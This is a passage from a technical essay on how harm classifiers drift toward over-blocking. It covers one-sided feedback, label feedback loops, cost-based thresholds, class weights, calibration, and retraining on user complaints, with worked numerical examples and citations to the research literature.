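*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives spam filtering as an example of one-sided feedback. People notice spam in their inbox but often don't check the spam folder, so the filter gets feedback only on the messages it delivers. In the extreme case for a harm classifier, its developers learn about every harm it misses and none of its false positives.

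A harm classifier that starts out permissive can learn from its own mistakes with far fewer errors than one that starts out strict, as an example from Raman and colleagues shows. If every kind of apple is good except one, a sorter who doesn't know which kind is rotten can taste everything, bite into one rotten apple, and never make another mistake. If every kind is rotten except one, a sorter who discards everything will keep throwing away the good kind without finding out, and one who tastes apples to look for it will mostly bite into rotten ones. In this second case, the number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of apples, whatever method the sorter uses.

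In the talk abstract *Topics in Spam Filtering*, Sculley (2007) attributed one-sided feedback to a "potentially lazy user" who labels only the messages in the inbox. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007) tested how such feedback affects learning algorithms. The paper calls mail that the filter delivers "positive", so a false positive is spam that reached the inbox, which corresponds to a missed harm for a harm classifier.

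One-sided feedback could severely impair the perceptron, a simple algorithm that changes its boundary only after a mistake. This is probably because the only mistakes it could learn about were spam messages in the inbox. Each one moved the boundary towards blocking more mail, and the perceptron never learned of a mistake that would move it back.

Margin-based learners, another family of algorithms, worked well without modification. They adjust not only after mistakes but also after correct decisions that were nearly wrong. If a legitimate message barely reaches the inbox, the algorithm moves the boundary away from it, which pushes the filter somewhat towards leniency without anyone checking the spam folder. This works only if the company records that the delivered message was legitimate, which a system that learns only from complaints would not do.

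Sculley's result is encouraging, but it comes from email in 2007, and later theory shows that such a learner can also get stuck. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) analyses a "greedy" learner, which refits its model after each round using the labels of the items it accepted and does nothing extra to learn about the rest. In the paper's example, one kind of item makes up a tenth of the total and has nothing in common with the others. It should be accepted, but only by a small margin.

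The first labels contain some random noise, so there is a fixed chance that the learner starts with this kind of item on the wrong side of the cutoff. It then rejects every such item and gets no more labels for them. Labels from the other nine tenths of items don't help, because those items share no features with the rejected ones. The losses therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For a harm classifier, the equivalent would be posts from a small hobby forum whose unusual vocabulary looked slightly suspicious in the first batch of data.

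The greedy learner in this example gets stuck, but it does not become steadily stricter. It has labels for everything it accepts, good and bad, so the harmless items it allows stay properly represented in its data. To become steadily stricter, a classifier would need both reports that cover only misses, which can push it to block more, and a lack of labels for blocked items, which can keep it from loosening again.

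### Releasing some blocked items at random

The classic remedy for one-sided feedback is to let through a random few of the items the classifier would have blocked, and to learn from what they turn out to be. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long showed how to convert an ordinary learning algorithm to do this. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as randomly reversing some of the rejections, less often over time.

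The best release rate depends on how many items arrive and how many wrong blocks the classifier must learn from. Suppose that T items arrive and that the classifier releases a random share r of those it would have blocked. Suppose also that it would stop making wrong blocks after k of them if it learned the truth about every item. Each wrong block has a probability r of coming to light, so the classifier makes about 1/r wrong blocks for each one it learns from, or k/r altogether. The releases also let through at most rT harmful items. The total, k/r + rT, is smallest when r = √(k/T), where it equals 2√(Tk).

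If the algorithm would also have missed m harmful items under full feedback, the total is m + 2√(Tk). This matches the upper limit on expected mistakes that Raman and colleagues attribute to the original work on apple tasting. That limit holds when at least one rule the algorithm can learn would sort every item correctly.

With a million items and both k and m equal to 10, the best release rate is about one in every 316 items the classifier would otherwise block. The limit on mistakes is then about 6,300, compared with 20 under full feedback. With 100 million items, the limit rises to about 63,000, but as a share of all items it falls from about 0.6% to 0.06%, so the classifier keeps improving.

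The formula counts releasing a harmful item and blocking a harmless one as equally bad. That's reasonable for spam, where a release puts one more piece of junk in somebody's inbox. On the hypothetical platform from the first table, with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier blocks 5,950 posts a day, of which 950 are harmful. If the platform released 1% of the blocked posts, about 60 would go out each day. About 50 would reveal a false positive and about 10 would be harmful.

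A company might tolerate ten more rude posts a day, but not ten more answers on how to culture a pathogen. If releasing a harmful item is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the best release rate in the million-item example drops from one in 316 to about one in 32,000. The expected number of wrong blocks rises from about 3,200 to as many as 316,000. The more dangerous the material, the less a company can learn by releasing it, so companies would know least about the false positives of their most cautious classifiers.

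Unlike most apple-tasting problems, harm classification lets people check rejected items without accepting them. A bank can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan, but a reviewer can read a blocked post, or a blocked request to an AI assistant, and the text is usually enough to settle whether it breaks the written policy. Auditing a random sample of blocked items can therefore reveal mistakes without letting harmful items through. Audits take reviewers' time, may expose private conversations to strangers, and may require reviewers who know enough biology or computer security to apply the policy. Despite these obstacles, when a company never learns about the harmless items it blocks, the main reason is that it hasn't checked.

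Later research by Jiang and colleagues suggests which items are most worth looking at. Their method adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimate and accepts the item if the total clears the cutoff. The allowance is large for items unlike anything the learner has labels for, so the learner would be more likely to accept items from a small group like the hobby forum. The method needs roughly 1/ε² rounds to bring its average loss down to a small level ε, while a learner that collects all its labels at the start and then stops is guaranteed to reach that level after about 1/ε³ rounds. The method also beat several standard methods on benchmark datasets. A company dealing with dangerous material could use the same rule to decide which blocked items reviewers should read, without releasing any.

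*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proved that learning methods without randomness can learn whatever randomised ones can, at least when some rule in the set being considered is always right, though their limit on mistakes is somewhat higher. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) looked at learners that can choose the order in which they handle items, like a company deciding whom to interview from a stack of applications. For some problems, that freedom keeps the number of mistakes very low. An audit team has much the same freedom when it reviews stored blocked posts, although it can read the bad ones without suffering the consequences.

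### When a block becomes a label

The drift described so far can occur even when every label is correct. It gets worse if the classifier's mistakes end up in the labels, which could happen if a company automatically stored blocked posts as examples of harm, or if reviewers saw the classifier's decision and usually deferred to it.

Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this with hospital records in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their model predicted which intensive care patients would die within 48 hours. They were concerned that a mistaken prediction might lead doctors to move a patient to end-of-life care, and that the patient might then die. The record would show a death, so the next version of the model would be trained as if the mistaken prediction had been correct.

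The simulation used about 31,000 records. The researchers trained a model on the earliest years, updated it each year with that year's data, and tested it on the next year's. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, they changed the recorded outcome to a death. This is the worst case, in which people always follow the model and the prediction always comes true.

The researchers compared two ways of setting the threshold. The first maximised the F1 score, a common measure that combines recall and precision. On the hospital data, this gave a false positive rate of 19%, meaning the model predicted death for 19% of the patients who would have survived. The second, their own alternative, accepted slightly worse initial performance to get a false positive rate of 9%. After 2002, the model with fewer false positives generally did better. On two other datasets, about incomes and credit risk,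 maximising F1 gave initial false positive rates of 12% and 36%, which would also leave many mistakes for later versions to learn from.

Correcting some of the labels helped even more than raising the threshold. Adam and colleagues tested two changes separately. They let a random half of the false positives keep their true labels, or they raised the threshold until the model made half as many false positives. Both left about the same number of wrong labels at the first update, but the model with randomly corrected labels held up better. Adam and colleagues explain that raising the threshold removes only the mistakes close to it, while random corrections can reach mistakes at any score, including those the model was most confident about. This is an argument for having reviewers check blocked items at every score, not just the borderline ones.

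Ordinary tests can miss the problem because, if a classifier's mistakes have entered the labels, a new version that repeats those mistakes will appear accurate. Trial runs in which nobody acts on the new model's decisions would not reveal it either, because a model that doesn't influence events cannot corrupt the record of them. Adam and colleagues make this point about similar trials in hospitals.

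The simulation shows what could happen in an extreme case, but it does not measure how often that happens. On a platform where independent reviewers check every new training example, wrongly blocked content would rarely be mislabeled as harmful. The risk is greater when a company uses one AI model to label another's training data and both models make the same mistakes.

Feedback from a classifier's decisions can also have the opposite effect, making it miss more harm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) examines risk scores that prompt people to act. If a score correctly warns that a patient is in danger and doctors save the patient, the record shows a good outcome. A model retrained on that record may underestimate the risk to similar patients. Similarly, if a harm classifier blocked nearly all scams of one type and the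 company then retrained it only on published posts, the new version would have little evidence that the scam was harmful and might let it through.

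## How do thresholds and class weights change the outcome?

In the previous section, the classifier began blocking angry posts once their score passed 0.5. That threshold makes sense only if a missed harm and a false positive are equally bad. A company that considers misses worse can lower the threshold or make harmful examples count more during training. Both methods move the same boundary, so a company that uses both without allowing for the overlap will block more than it intended.

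### From costs to a threshold

A threshold can be calculated from the costs of the two mistakes, as Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, explains. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful. Blocking the item is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the average cost of blocking is (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive. The average cost of allowing it is p times the cost of a miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking is at least as cheap as allowing when

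p / (1 − p) ≥ cost of a false positive / cost of a miss.

The left side is the odds of harm. Written as a probability, the threshold is

t = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false positive, the threshold t is 1/11, or about 0.09. Among items right at this threshold, the company blocks ten harmless ones for each harmful one. Doctors reason the same way about treatment. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor who treats everyone with at least a 10% risk of a disease, and so accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one.

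The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false positive, so a company does not have to put a figure on either mistake alone. This ratio can differ between items. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the full amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment, so it has reason to refuse large payments at a lower probability of fraud. A company could set a threshold of 0.09 for insults and 0.0001 for help with biological weapons, if it considered a miss on biological weapons 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. A very low threshold is therefore not evidence of drift by itself. Anthropic's safety margin, for example, may reflect a deliberate judgement about how bad each mistake is.

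The formula for the threshold t does not include the base rate of harmful posts. If harmful posts become more common, a good classifier gives more posts a high score and blocks more of them at the same threshold. A rise in reported misses is therefore no reason to lower t unless the company has also changed its view of how bad a miss is compared with a wrongly blocked post.

One-sided reports can still distort the threshold if a company tries to minimise the damage from the mistakes it hears about. If it hears about a share a of misses and a share b of false positives, it would block when the odds of harm reach b/a times the true ratio of a false positive's damage to a miss's damage. With the report rates from the earlier example (40% of misses and 2% of false positives), the required odds fall from 1/10 to 1/200, and t falls from 0.09 to about 0.005. The company would then treat a miss as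 200 times as bad as a false positive, although it believes a miss is only ten times as bad.

### Class weights and oversampling

Many training algorithms minimize the number of mistakes, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved that changing the number of harmless training examples makes such an algorithm behave as if it used a different threshold. For a target threshold t, the company multiplies the number of harmless examples by t/(1 − t). With t = 1/11, it keeps one harmless example in ten.

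Since only the balance between the classes matters, the company could instead keep all the harmless examples and give each harmful one a class weight of 10. Or it could oversample by including ten copies of each harmful example. In theory, either method multiplies the classifier's learned odds of harm by ten, so an item with true odds of 1/10 gets learned odds of 1, which is a score of 0.5.

The reported misses in the previous section acted like an unintended class weight. After four rounds, they had tripled the learned odds for the kinds of post that the classifier still let through.

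A similar distortion occurs when a company collects extra harmful examples because they are rare. Suppose half of the training examples are harmful, but the true base rate is 1%. The odds of harm are 1 to 1 in the training data and 1 to 99 in live traffic, so the classifier's odds are 99 times too high. Dividing them by 99 corrects them. This adjustment is called prior correction, and Elkan gives a general formula.

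| Score from the classifier | True probability of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

A post that this classifier scores at 0.5 is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. If a platform automatically removed posts scoring 0.99 or higher, as in the TSPA example, half of those right at the threshold would be harmless.

Prior correction assumes that the harmful and harmless examples in the training data each resemble their counterparts in live traffic, and that only the proportions differ. Reported misses break this assumption because they are the harmful items that were hardest for the old classifier to recognise. Training on them raises the scores of angry posts that mention a weapon and may leave the scores of obvious threats unchanged. Dividing every score's odds by the same number would then lower the scores of the angry posts too little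 and those of the obvious threats too much.

Liu (2026) found a comparable failure in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. Prior correction repaired the scores of models trained on fewer examples of the common class, but not the scores of models trained with SMOTE. Liu attributes this to SMOTE changing what the rare examples look like as well as how many there are.

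### Counting the same cost twice

Suppose one team gives harmful examples a weight of 10 because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and another team then sets the threshold at 1/11 for the same reason. The weight multiplies the learned odds of harm by ten, and the threshold blocks any item whose learned odds are at least 1/10. The classifier therefore blocks items whose true odds of harm are as low as 1/100, a probability of about 0.0099.

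| Class weight on harmful examples | Threshold | True probability needed for a block | Harmless items blocked per harmful one, at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/11 | 0.091 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 10 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.0099 | 100 |

At a base rate of 1%, the last row describes a classifier that would block a post it knew nothing about.

Other distortions multiply in the same way. A company that trained on data in which half the posts were harmful, then applied t = 1/11 without correcting for the base rate, would block posts with a true probability of harm as low as about 0.1%. In the double-counting example, four rounds of one-sided reports could lower the probability required for blocking from 1% to about 0.3% for the kinds of post affected.

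Provost (2001) pointed out in *Provost on dealing with the case when one class is rare*, a message to the newsletter KDnuggets, that some researchers had made a related mistake. They had changed the class balance in experiments without recalculating the threshold, which called their results into question. For some standard learning methods, Elkan recommends the simpler procedure of training on the data as they are and accounting for how serious each kind of error is only when setting the threshold. Anyone who wants to know how serious the company considers a miss then only has to look at the threshold.

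### When class weights stop working

In large neural networks, class weights may have much less effect than this arithmetic suggests. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They tried class weights from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs.

Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many pictures a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relationship remained. For a typical test picture, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label. Networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed about as often, at 78%.

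Class weights matter when a model can only avoid some training errors by making others. A large network can often fit every training example, and its decision boundary then depends on where the examples lie and hardly at all on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a mathematical account of this effect.

More recent research suggests that weights mainly change the order in which a network learns. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on images of four handwritten digits, with ten times as many examples of two digits as of the other two. Without weights, the network began to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183 of training. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training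 with or without weights eventually reaches the same result.

Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values in the model, restored part of the effect of class weights. But in a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), L2 helped on one image task and did not help when one class was much rarer than the other. A company may therefore find it hard to predict how much effect a given class weight will have.

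Class weights should also matter when a company briefly fine-tunes a language model on new reports. Engineers usually adapt BERT, an older language model, to a new task in three or four passes through the data. In Byrd and Lipton's test, the most heavily weighted versions needed more than 100 passes before their predictions settled.

Changing which examples are in the training data has a more lasting effect than changing their weights. When Byrd and Lipton removed many pictures of one animal, the network labelled more test pictures as the other animal, and reweighting the examples did not correct the imbalance. This suggests that if a company's training set has filled up with reported misses, giving the harmless examples more weight may not be enough. Adding new harmless examples is likely to work better.

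The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) provides direct evidence that the balance of training examples affects harm classifiers built on language models. Qwen3Guard is a family of such classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba. Preliminary experiments began with equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Doubling the proportion of safe examples made the model change its verdict on some borderline items from unsafe to safe. The report doesn't quantify this effect, and a later passage describes the opposite effect, probably because of a labelling error.

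### Scores that are not probabilities

A cost-based threshold works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 9% of the items with a score of 0.09 are harmful. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested how methods for balancing the classes affect calibration. They trained models with and without balancing on records of 3,369 patients with tumours in or near the ovaries, about 20% of which were malignant.

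Balancing barely changed how well the models ranked patients by risk. At a threshold of 0.5, the standard model trained on the original data detected only 31% of the cancers. After balancing, the models detected 69% to 75%, but lowering the original model's threshold to 0.192 had a similar effect, as Elkan's theorem would predict.

However, the balanced models greatly overestimated each patient's risk. In the van den Goorbergh team's simulations where 1% of patients had the disease, balancing inflated the odds by a factor of about 90 or more, close to the 99 from the prior correction formula. In the cancer data, using the inflated scores with a threshold of 0.3 or higher was worse than treating nobody, after accounting for the harm of unnecessary treatment.

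These results come from logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Liu tested two methods that combine many decision trees on five public datasets and measured expected calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The error was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights and 0.186 when Liu discarded examples of the common class. Much of that last increase came from one dataset that was left with only about 50 training examples. On average, discarding examples also raised the F1 score, so a team that watched only F1 could have missed the worse calibration.

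Harm classifiers built on language models are often poorly calibrated to begin with. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% for users' requests and 11.4% for assistants' answers. Several models gave confidence scores of at least 90% for most of their classifications, including many wrong ones. Applying t = 1/11 directly to such scores would not produce the intended trade-off.

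Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, trained a classifier that skips this step and gives a probability of harm. An operator can choose the threshold at which the system cuts off an assistant's answer. On assistants' answers, the new classifier's average F1 score was slightly higher than that of a classifier that reasons first (77.3 against 76.6).

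Qwen3Guard offers two settings instead of a continuous range of thresholds. It labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. On users' requests, the largest model had a higher F1 score in strict mode on the Aegis dataset (91.4, compared with 76.0 in loose mode), but a higher score in loose mode on ToxicChat (82.8, compared with 68.9 in strict mode). The model was the same, but the datasets were labelled using different lines between safe and unsafe.

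Adjusting a threshold cannot fully make up for such differences in policy. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test with strict, moderate and loose definitions of harm, based on five levels of severity. They chose a separate threshold for each definition, but Qwen3Guard's F1 score on users' requests was still 19.2% lower under the loose definition than under the strict one. A score trained to measure confidence that something breaks a rule does not necessarily measure severity. For example, a classifier may be nearly certain that a mild insult breaks a rule but unsure about a vague question about explosives, even though the question may be more dangerous.

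Ding and colleagues trained their own model to score severity from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three definitions. A change in strictness then shows up as a change in one number, as long as the meaning of the scores stays stable.

### Four ways to set the threshold after retraining

After each retraining, a company can keep the same threshold or choose a new one that holds constant a quantity such as recall, precision or the share of traffic blocked. Each rule responds differently to drift in the scores.

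The platform in the first table receives 100,000 posts a day and uses a threshold of 0.9. It blocks 700 of the 1,000 harmful posts and 200 harmless ones. Suppose retraining raises every score without changing the posts' ranking, so that a post that used to score 0.7 now scores 0.9. The middle column below shows how many harmless posts the platform would then block under each rule.

In the last column, the classifier stays the same, but harmful posts fall from 1% of traffic to 0.2%. Both columns assume that the company measures recall and precision accurately.

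| Rule | Harmless posts blocked after scores rise | Harmless posts blocked after harm becomes rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep t at 0.9 | 1,200 | about 200 |
| Hold recall at 70% | 200 | about 200 |
| Hold precision at 78% | 200 | at most 40 |
| Block 0.9% of traffic | 200 | about 740 |

If the threshold t stays fixed, the platform blocks more posts as the classifier's scores drift upward. The company's records show the same threshold even though its meaning has changed. The other rules all raise the threshold until the platform blocks the same posts as before.

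Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how much damage a fixed threshold can do. They studied probes, small classifiers that detect harmful requests from a language model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, then updated the language model without changing the probe or threshold.

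The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons in the first phase of the study, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. In the second phase, which used different kinds of update, it at least doubled in two of nine comparisons and fell by at least half in one. These updates had nothing to do with error reports, so the results show that the false positive rate at a fixed threshold can change sharply after an update, but not that retraining on reports makes classifiers stricter.

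The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, so a company that tested only the ranking would have missed the change. In the first phase, choosing new thresholds on stored harmless requests brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine comparisons.

Adjusting the threshold to hold recall constant cancels a uniform rise in scores, but it also lowers the threshold when harmful posts become subtler, a weakness described in the first section.

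If a company holds precision constant as harm becomes rarer, it has to raise the threshold to keep most of its blocks correct. The higher threshold blocks fewer harmless posts but misses more harm. For a severe danger with a very low base rate, a high precision target might allow almost no blocking.

Blocking a fixed share of traffic is the easiest rule to apply because it needs no labels. It also suits a company that can review only a certain number of posts a day. But if harmful posts become rarer, the company still blocks 900 posts a day, and more of them are harmless. So the rule cancels drift from retraining but can still widen the category of posts treated as harmful. If abuse suddenly surges, the rule lets most of the extra harm through.

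The company must also recalculate the threshold on current traffic to keep the share constant. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person or a stronger model. Its developers set a confidence threshold meant to let it decide 80% of cases. Without a calibration step in training, it decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three new datasets.

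Adjusting the threshold to meet an overall target cannot cancel drift that affects only some kinds of post. Suppose retraining on reports pushes 200 angry posts a day above the threshold, 60 of them harmful. The platform's precision falls from 78% to 69%, so the company raises the threshold to restore it. If the angry posts score high enough to stay blocked, the company releases other posts instead, including harmful ones. Overall precision returns to 78%, but 70% of the blocked angry posts are still harmless. To notice this, the company would have to measure precision separately for different kinds of post.

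### Why recalibration needs a random audit sample

Recalibration adjusts scores after training so that they match actual frequencies. The simplest version multiplies all the odds by one number, chosen so that the average predicted probability matches the share of harmful items. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues did this using the original, unbalanced data, the average overestimate in their simulations almost disappeared. In Liu's study, a more flexible method reduced the calibration error of models trained with SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021.

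A company could therefore keep a cost-based threshold and recalibrate the scores after every retraining. The threshold would then keep its meaning, and the company would block less when harm became rarer. But recalibration requires items that represent the traffic the classifier handles, and reported errors do not.

On the invented platform, 1,150 posts a day score between 0.7 and 0.9, and 150 of them (13%) are harmful. With a threshold of 0.9, the platform allows them all. If people report 40% of the harmful ones, the company receives 60 valid reports. It receives none about the 1,000 harmless posts, because allowing them was correct, so anyone judging from the reports alone would conclude that every post in this range is harmful.

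The only errors above the threshold are false positives, so every valid report there concerns a harmless post. A recalibration fitted only to reported errors would map low scores to harm and high scores to safety.

A company might try to fix this by counting every blocked post as harmful unless someone successfully appeals. A threshold of 0.9 produces 900 blocks. If users report 2% of false positives, there are four successful appeals, so precision appears to be 99.6% when it is really 78%. At a threshold of 0.5, precision appears to be 98.3% but is really 16%. A company with a precision target of 95% would conclude that it could safely use the lower threshold.

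Knowing the report rates would only partly solve the problem. If a company knew that people report 40% of misses, it could multiply those reports by 2.5 to estimate the total number of misses. But if there were 1,000 harmless posts and no reports about them, the company could not estimate their number this way, because zero times any multiplier is still zero.

A random audit sample includes these posts in their true proportion, but drawing it evenly from all traffic can require a lot of labelling. Reviewers who labelled 1,000 posts a day would need a month to see about 345 posts from the 0.7 to 0.9 range, about 45 of them harmful. They could instead pick 345 posts at random from that range and sample the other ranges the same way. If the company knows how many posts each range contains, it can combine the results into an estimate for all traffic.

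*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves an upper limit on the false positive rate when a company sets the threshold using independent random samples of safe items. With 10,000 safe items and a target of 1%, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 2.4%. The paper adds that limiting false positives does not by itself limit missed harms, so an audit also needs enough harmful items.

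The sample must also be recent and come from the right users. Shire and Kim cite concurrent research in which resetting a threshold on harmless requests worked only if those requests came from the same population as the ones originally used to validate the threshold. A sample of last year's English conversations may be of little use for estimating a classifier's mistakes on this year's Russian programming questions.

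Even with a perfect sample, standard recalibration methods keep posts in the same order, so they cannot move angry posts wrongly suspected of being harmful below harmless posts that already score lower. They also fit the scores to the reviewers' labels, so if reviewers have gradually become stricter, the recalibrated scores will match the stricter labels. Reviewers could check for this by relabelling some old posts without seeing the original decisions.

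## Does the expansion stop by itself?

A company without an audit sample can still use complaints to set its threshold (t). It could lower the threshold by a small step after each valid report of a missed harm and raise it by an equal step after each valid report of a false positive. As the threshold falls, reports of missed harms become rarer and reports of false positives more common, until the steps down and up cancel out.

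With M misses and F false positives a day, and report rates of a and b, this happens when

aM = bF.

The expansion normally stops at the threshold where reports of misses balance complaints about wrong blocks, and that threshold depends on who complains. When the threshold is higher, reports of misses outnumber the complaints and push it down, and when it is lower, the complaints push it back up.

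### Where the complaints balance

In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 items a day, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier scores each item on an open-ended scale, so the scores are not probabilities. They follow a bell curve centred on 0 for harmless items and on 2 for harmful items, both with a standard deviation of 1. In every row below, people report 20% of misses.

| False positives reported (b) | Resting threshold | Missed harms | False positives | Implied cost of a miss, in false positives |
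|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.46 | 68 | 68 | 5 |
| 1% | 1.52 | 32 | 633 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 11 | 2,186 | 157 |
| 0 | none | falls towards 0 | rises towards 9,900 | no limit |

Elkan's rule sets a threshold from how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, and the last column applies it in reverse. At a threshold of t, the odds that an item is harmful are e^(2t − 2)/99, so blocking there makes sense only if a miss is 99 × e^(2 − 2t) times as bad as a false positive. At 1.52 the ratio is 35. An operator who believed that a miss was ten times as bad would still reach 1.52, because the retraining rule doesn't use that belief.

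Even with equal reporting, the operator in the first row behaves as if a miss were five times as bad as a false positive. A company that considered them equally bad would set the threshold at about 3.30 and accept 90 misses and 5 false positives. The complaint rule balances the number of mistakes of each kind, whereas the company would weigh the benefit of moving the threshold one more step against the harm.

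When nobody reports false positives, the threshold never stops falling, but its fall slows. With steps of 0.01, it would take about 16 weeks to fall from 2.46 to 0, where the classifier blocks half of all harmless items. Falling from 0 to −1 would take more than three years, because people would have hardly any misses left to report.

As long as some people report false positives, the expansion can reverse when the pressure behind it eases. If b rose from 1% to 20%, the threshold would climb from 1.52 back to 2.46. If b stayed at 1% and the number of harmful items fell from 100 to 20, the threshold would climb to about 2.04.

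### The same rule in psychology

Psychologists use a procedure like this on purpose to find how strong a signal must be for a person to detect it. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed making the signal one step weaker after each correct answer and three steps stronger after each wrong one. The level settles where the person answers correctly 75% of the time, because the weakening and strengthening steps then balance (1 × 75% = 3 × 25%). With equal steps it would settle at 50%, which is useless in a test where guessing already gives 50%.

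An operator could correct for uneven reporting in the same way. If people report 20% of misses and 1% of false positives, raising the threshold by 20 steps for each reported false positive would bring it back to 2.46. But the operator would need to know both report rates, which can't be worked out from complaints alone.

Kaernbach also describes an earlier experiment that resembles uneven reporting even more closely. Tyler and Gorea made the signal stronger after every wrong answer but weaker after only a random third of the correct ones. Ignoring two thirds of the correct answers has the same effect as making the downward steps a third as large, so their procedure also settled at 75%, not the 79% they had expected. They made this mistake even though they saw every answer, so an operator who sees only complaints could easily do worse.

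Chance also moves the threshold. In Kaernbach's simulations, runs with large steps reached the right region quickly and then fluctuated around it. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated systems that could retrain only a limited number of times. Systems that retrained whenever the recent error rate crossed a limit used most of their retrainings in response to noise, before the data had really changed. A single version that is stricter than the last is therefore weak evidence of a trend.

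### When history cannot matter

The complaint model moves only a threshold, and it assumes that people keep posting the same things. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general theory of predictions that change what they predict. It covers full retraining and allows what people post to change in response to the model. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

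They call a model stable if retraining it on the data it gives rise to produces the same model again. Under certain conditions, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

εβ/γ.

ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how much the training signal changes when the data change, and γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the remaining distance to a stable model. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

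When εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. If one classifier became too strict during a crisis and another did not, retraining would bring both to the same model, so a ratchet is impossible.

A stable resting point can still be a bad one. The one at 1.52 blocks 633 harmless items a day to stop 68 harmful ones. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model stays close to the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model, but that result assumes the company trains on the errors it cares about. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out that a predictor can even be well calibrated on the outcomes it causes while having the highest possible average loss. A company therefore cannot conclude from steady, accurate-looking scores that its classifier has settled at a good resting point.

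The guarantee against a ratchet requires, among other things, that traffic depends only on the current model, that the company retrains only on current data, and that it learns the correct label of everything, including what it blocked. All three assumptions can fail for harm classifiers.

### Complaints that dry up and harms that change shape

People who complain without result may stop complaining. Suppose a scandal leads people to report every miss, so a rises from 20% to 100% while b stays at 1%. The threshold falls from 1.52 to about 1.00, and false positives rise from 633 to about 1,580 a day. If b is still 1% when attention fades and a returns to 20%, the threshold should climb back to 1.52. But if b has dropped to 0.2% because blocked users have given up, a is still 100 times b, and the threshold stays at about 1.00.

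Some blocked users may leave altogether, as some people do after an AI assistant refuses a request. Of the 100 angry posts in the earlier example, 30 were threats and 70 were harmless. If a classifier blocked them all and the people who wrote 50 of the harmless ones left, 30 of the remaining 50 posts would be threats. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would then be right to block this kind of post. A random audit of current traffic would confirm that, because it would not include posts from the people who left after being wrongly blocked.

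*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this a self-fulfilling loop, in which predictions make the predicted kind of case more common. Evasion is a self-defeating loop. Once a filter catches one kind of spam, spammers write something else, and the company has to keep retraining it.

Evasion can lower the resting point a long way. In the invented example, suppose that harmful posters reword everything until all 100 items get through at any threshold. With a at 20% and b at 1%, the operator receives 20 valid reports of misses a day and keeps lowering the threshold until 2,000 false positives produce 20 complaints, at a threshold of about 0.83. The classifier then blocks a fifth of all harmless items and no harmful ones.

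Evasion keeps downward pressure on the threshold, but the threshold still settles, and it rises again if the evaders leave. Evasion becomes more dangerous when the company also keeps every report it receives.

### Reports that never expire

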